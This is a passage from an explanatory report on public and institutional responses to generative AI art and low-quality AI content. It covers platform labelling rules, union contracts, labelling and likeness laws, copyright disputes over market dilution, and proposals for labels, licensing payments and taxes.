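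### Whether anyone hears the artists

Artists have a lot at stake too, but their views may not reach the people who make the rules. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* compares survey answers from 252 artists with public debate about AI art between 2013 and 2025. The researchers cut 125 documents into 1,736 passages and used software to sort them into 20 topics by meaning. They turned the artists' answers into short statements, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers", and found the topic closest to each.

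Ninety-five percent of the artists' statements fell under two topics. None fell under fifteen other topics, which held 58 percent of the passages and included three on copyright and legal protection. The researchers conclude that people discuss artists in public debate without including them.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The software put all 252 statements about who should own generated pictures in one topic, about authenticity and creativity, whatever the artist's opinion was. It may therefore have responded to wording that the statements shared. One of the topics without any artists' statements is called "Artist Reflections on Technology", so it presumably includes some artists' views. The researchers did test whether the gap arose because short statements differ in style from long passages, and it remained when they used short sentences from the documents instead. Their search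 for sentences about paying artists is better evidence. Only 27 of the 150 sentences it returned were clearly about payment, so the documents seem to contain little on a question that any licensing law would have to settle.

### Platform rules

Platforms can change their rules faster than legislatures can change laws. In YouGov's January survey, 56 percent of Americans thought the major social media sites were not strict enough about what people post.

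| Service | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | April and October 2025 | Labels on generated pictures, then a setting to see fewer of them |
| Deezer | June 2025 and late 2026 | Labels on generated tracks, then a switch that removes them from search |
| TikTok | November 2025 | A setting to see fewer generated videos |
| LinkedIn | July 2026 | A "Seems like AI slop" button |
| YouTube | July 2026 | Tighter rules on which AI videos can earn money |
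| Spotify | August 2026 | An "AI Personas" label for generated artists |

Deezer attributes its switch to demand from users. In a November 2025 survey that it commissioned from Ipsos, 45 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully generated music and 66 percent would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, so at least 11 percent held both views. Public opinion explains Deezer's earlier measures less well. The company was labelling generated tracks and leaving them out of recommendations before the survey, and its stated reasons were transparency and fraud.

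The switch will probably make little difference to most listeners, who rarely hear generated tracks unless they look for them. It could matter more to musicians whose work Deezer mislabels as AI-generated, because their music would disappear from some people's searches. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts the error rate below one in 10,000 human-made tracks, which would mean up to about nine mislabelled tracks a day.

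Spotify's scheme starts with artists labeling themselves as AI-generated. Fortune (2026) reports that the service won't put their songs in suggested playlists unless a listener opts in. Because labeled artists lose recommendations, the uploaders who most want to deceive listeners have the most reason not to use the label. The pressure in music comes partly from musicians, who fear that generated tracks will shrink their share of royalties, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

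Pinterest says it acted after users complained. *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) describes software that labels a picture based on information stored in the file or signs of AI in the picture itself. A later setting lets people see fewer generated pictures in chosen categories, such as home décor, and they can reverse the choice at any time (PPC Land, 2025). When it introduced the setting, Pinterest claimed in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that generative AI made up "57% of all online material". Bestvater and colleagues later estimated the share at 10 percent for English-language web pages.

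The results on Pinterest seem mixed. The artist Eva Toorenent told 404 Media that she had slowly cleared most generated pictures from her board by rejecting them one at a time. Another artist, Zakuga, was fighting an "AI modified" label. Settings like these also leave viewers to filter out content they never asked for. TikTok's setting was already available when Kapwing opened its new account in 2026 and was shown mostly AI videos. New users have not changed any settings, and many probably never will.

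LinkedIn asks users to flag suspected AI content with a "seems like AI slop" button. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that they did so in the button's first two weeks, and that views of what LinkedIn classes as slop fell by 40 percent. LinkedIn defined slop and measured the fall itself, and it did not publish a comparison group, so some of the fall may have other causes. TechRadar's opinion piece *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* describes the writer's feed as still full of slop. Clicks also record only users' suspicions, and some users may click the button to insult dull writing, as some book reviewers do by calling it AI-generated.

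Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reports that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a priority for 2026. Under rules that took effect on 16 July, channels built on repetitive AI videos, emotionally manipulative content or AI presenters discussing sensitive topics find it harder to qualify for payment (TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026)). YouTube does not ban AI videos. According to Tubefilter, it also renamed its "Inauthentic Content" policy "Generic or Repetitive". The new name describes the offence better, because a person can make a generic video without AI. Windows Central's *YouTube ramps up campaign against AI slop* explains that creators had misread an earlier update as an attack on AI videos, clips and reactions in general.

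Cutting off payment gives people less reason to flood a platform. Someone who spends $200 on 100 clips in the hope of one hit would lose all of it if YouTube refused to pay for the hit. The rule doesn't deter people who earn money elsewhere, for example by selling a course in the video description, and it doesn't remove their clips from feeds. YouTube has not shown how much slop people saw before and after the change.

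These companies are not hostile to generative AI. More than a million channels used YouTube's own AI creation tools every day in December 2025, and eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting 'AI Slop' Is a 2026 Priority* (2026) reports that the company planned to add more. LinkedIn did remove an AI feature that rewrote users' posts, but replaced it with one that proofreads them. Disapproval has therefore mostly led platforms to limit the volume of poor content, which also annoys their users and advertisers. None of the rules in the table deals with training on artists' work without consent or aims to replace lost commissions.

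### Union contracts

Screenwriters and actors won the first major limits on generative AI at work by striking. The Writers Guild of America was on strike from May to September 2023. Under its agreement, studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated. AI output does not count as source material, so a studio can't have a chatbot draft a script and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. The guild did not win a ban on training models with writers' scripts, but it reserved the right to object.

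The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November 2023. Its agreement requires a performer's consent to a reasonably specific use before a studio makes or uses a digital replica. If a replica appears in scenes that would have taken the actor three days to film, the studio owes three days' pay, so it has little reason to use a replica just to save on the actor. The protection is weaker against synthetic performers who resemble nobody in particular, because a studio only has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

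Organised workers drove these agreements, although public opinion probably helped. Gallup found in August 2023 that 72 percent of Americans sympathised more with the writers than with the studios. The agreements address displacement and the use of people's likenesses, but the number of jobs they saved is hard to measure because film and television production fell for other reasons at about the same time.

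Later contracts extended the approach. Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, and the agreement they approved a year later requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company can't use their replicas to keep working without them. The film and television contracts of 2023 lasted only about three years, which meant bargaining over AI again in 2026 and gave both sides a chance to update the terms as the tools changed.

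Illustrators can't easily copy this model. Most work freelance, and US competition law generally treats independent businesses that agree on prices as a cartel. Their protection comes from individual clients that ban generated work in their contracts, such as the publishers that respondents described to Jiang and colleagues.

### Labelling and likeness laws

China and the European Union have the broadest labelling laws, both aimed mainly at deception.

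| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, later for generators already on sale |
| Hidden mark in the file | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Required on content that could mislead the public | Required on deepfakes and some text about public affairs |
| Duty of platforms | Check files for marks and label suspected AI content | Not part of this duty |
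| Main exception | Users can ask for a copy without a visible label and take on the duty themselves | A lighter label for art, satire and fiction |

In April 2021, before image generators reached the public, the European Commission proposed requiring people to disclose deepfakes, so recent anger at generated pictures did not create that duty. Lawmakers added the requirement for hidden marks after ChatGPT appeared. In China, the internet regulator led the work on the rules, and it had sought to control online information long before generative AI. It is too early to judge the European rules. China's have been in force for over a year, but counting labels would not show whether fewer people were deceived.

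Laws on sexual images followed public anger more closely. After the Grok pictures spread, European lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" apps to the EU's AI Act. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how well it works. The United States had already passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, with two votes against in the House of Representatives. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or generated, of people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

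Organised creators were behind several other laws on likeness. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, extended its protection of people's likenesses to their voices in 2024. In 2025, New York passed a law, supported by SAG-AFTRA, that requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. These laws pass fairly easily because the victim is identifiable and few companies want to defend the practice. Copyright legislation is harder to pass because AI developers have a great deal to lose.

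### Copyright and the flooding of markets

In Britain, organised creators stopped a change they opposed. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train AI on published work unless the owner had opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released a nearly silent album in protest, newspapers ran a joint campaign, and the consultation drew over 11,000 responses. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 88 percent wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, and 3 percent backed the government's proposal. Because people choose whether to answer a consultation, these figures show how strongly creators felt, not what the British public thought. By March 2026 the government no longer had a preferred option.

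The creators kept the existing law but gained no new payments. That law may also cover less than they hoped. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that the model itself was not an infringing copy.

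In the United States, the legal argument depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the copying's effect on the market for the original work. The usual harm is substitution, where people read a pirated copy of a novel instead of buying it. Market dilution is a newer idea, in which a model trained on novels can produce so many competing ones that each author sells less, even if it never reproduces any of the originals.

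Two federal judges in California disagreed about dilution in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup compared the complaint that AI would produce competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. He ruled that training was fair use, as Faivre and Cen note, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria thought that dilution would often defeat a claim of fair use, but Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Neither ruling binds other courts. The US Copyright Office had supported the dilution argument in a draft report a month earlier.

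Supporters of the dilution argument say that copyright exists to give people a reason to create. If copying a million novels leads to a flood of books that makes novel-writing unprofitable, they argue, the copying defeats that purpose as surely as piracy would. Opponents reply that copyright protects an author's words, not a share of the market. A new romance writer who learned by reading other romances also takes sales from their authors, and nobody thinks that writer owes them money. Supporters answer that no human writer could match the volume. That is true, but copyright law has never limited how much lawful competition an author must face.

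Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of self-published fiction and Goldberg and Lam's study of a stock image site both found losses for human-made work, which is better evidence than the plaintiffs had in *Kadrey*. But neither study fully answers the legal question, because the harm has to come from the copying, not from AI in general. Suppose a novel earns $1,000 at launch but would have earned $1,200 without competition from AI books. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could have produced 80 percent of those competitors, the unlicensed copying explains only about $40 of the $200 loss. Developers would argue that such a model could have produced nearly all of the competitors, and authors that it could have produced almost none. The visual artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, began in January 2023, and a judge let its main copyright claims go forward in August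 2024.

### Labels, payments and taxes

Each of the main remedies deals with some of the costs that people name and leaves others alone.

| Complaint | Labels | Payment for training | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Help if buyers prefer human work | Little effect, since generators still compete | Could fund support for artists |
| Use without consent | No effect | Addressed, if artists can refuse | No effect |
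| Volume of poor content | Help if people can filter by label | Little effect | Help if charged on publishing |
| Deception | Partly addressed | No effect | Little effect |
| Energy and water use | No effect | No effect | Addressed, if charged on use |
| Concentrated wealth | No effect | Some income shared | Addressed, depending on design |

Labels have the most public support and are probably the cheapest of the three. Much of the harm falls on honest users, because an AI label lowers ratings and trust, while people who want to deceive have a strong incentive to remove it. Labels can also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Suppose 30 of every 100 clips are generated and labels catch 24 of them. Only 6 of the 76 unlabelled clips are then fake, which is 8 percent, compared with 30 percent before labelling. Viewers would have good reason to trust unlabelled clips more, but they would also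 trust the remaining fakes more.

A single label is too broad for much professional work. "AI modified" could describe a painting whose sky the artist extended with software, or a picture that nobody drew any part of. Separate labels for "made by AI" and "edited with AI" would be fairer, though detection software can't reliably tell how much of a picture a person made.

Licensing payments address the complaint about consent more directly. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, argued that AI companies should pay creators. Pinterest has an interest in the outcome because it hosts many of the pictures in question. AI companies have already made several payments. Universal Music and Warner Music settled lawsuits against AI music companies in late 2025 and agreed to license their recordings.

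Individual illustrators would probably receive very little if AI companies paid for training images. The Anthropic settlement came to $3,000 a book because the company had used pirated copies and faced very large damages. Developers train image generators on billions of pictures. If a company paid $100 million for 5 billion of them, each would earn 2 cents, and an illustrator with 1,000 pictures online would get $20. Large owners such as record companies and picture agencies would do much better. High fees could also protect the biggest AI firms from smaller rivals that can't afford them. Generators would still compete with the people who received the money. Many of the artists in Lovato and colleagues' survey did not ask for payment.

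Taxes could raise money for people harmed by AI even when no court finds that a company broke the law. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes can discourage harmful activity, distribute gains and pay for regulators. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to create a public fund. Virginia has approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

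The public seems open to such taxes, but the evidence is thin. Blue Rose Research, which also tests campaign messages for Democrats, found that 49 percent of Americans preferred to fund a programme to protect workers from AI with a tax on the companies that profit most from it, while 27 percent preferred a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Respondents could not choose another source of money or reject both taxes, so the result probably overstates support. Few artists asked for a tax when Lovato and colleagues gave them a list of options, though one wrote that companies and individuals should pay a new tax to use AI art trained on an artist's work.

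Faivre and Cen admit that AI taxes have practical problems. Companies may pass the cost on to customers or move their computing abroad, there is no settled definition of an AI service, and the harm from a generated picture is hard to price. They think taxes are poorly suited to rights violations, which is what artists allege when they object to the use of their pictures without permission.

A tax on generating pictures or videos would also be poorly targeted. In the earlier example of a video platform, each clip was worth 1 unit to the person posting it and did 2 units of harm to other users in total. A tax of 2 units per clip would stop these uploads, but if the government charged it on generation, it would also stop a family from making a private clip worth 1 unit that cluttered nobody's feed. People who ran a generator on their own computer would avoid the tax altogether.

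A charge on publishing would fit the harm better, and a platform could introduce one without a law. For example, a music service might ask for a $1 deposit on each track and return it once 100 real people had listened. A musician who released ten songs a year would risk $10, while someone who uploaded 10,000 generated tracks would risk $10,000. Unknown musicians would lose their deposits more often than famous ones, even though they did not cause the flood.
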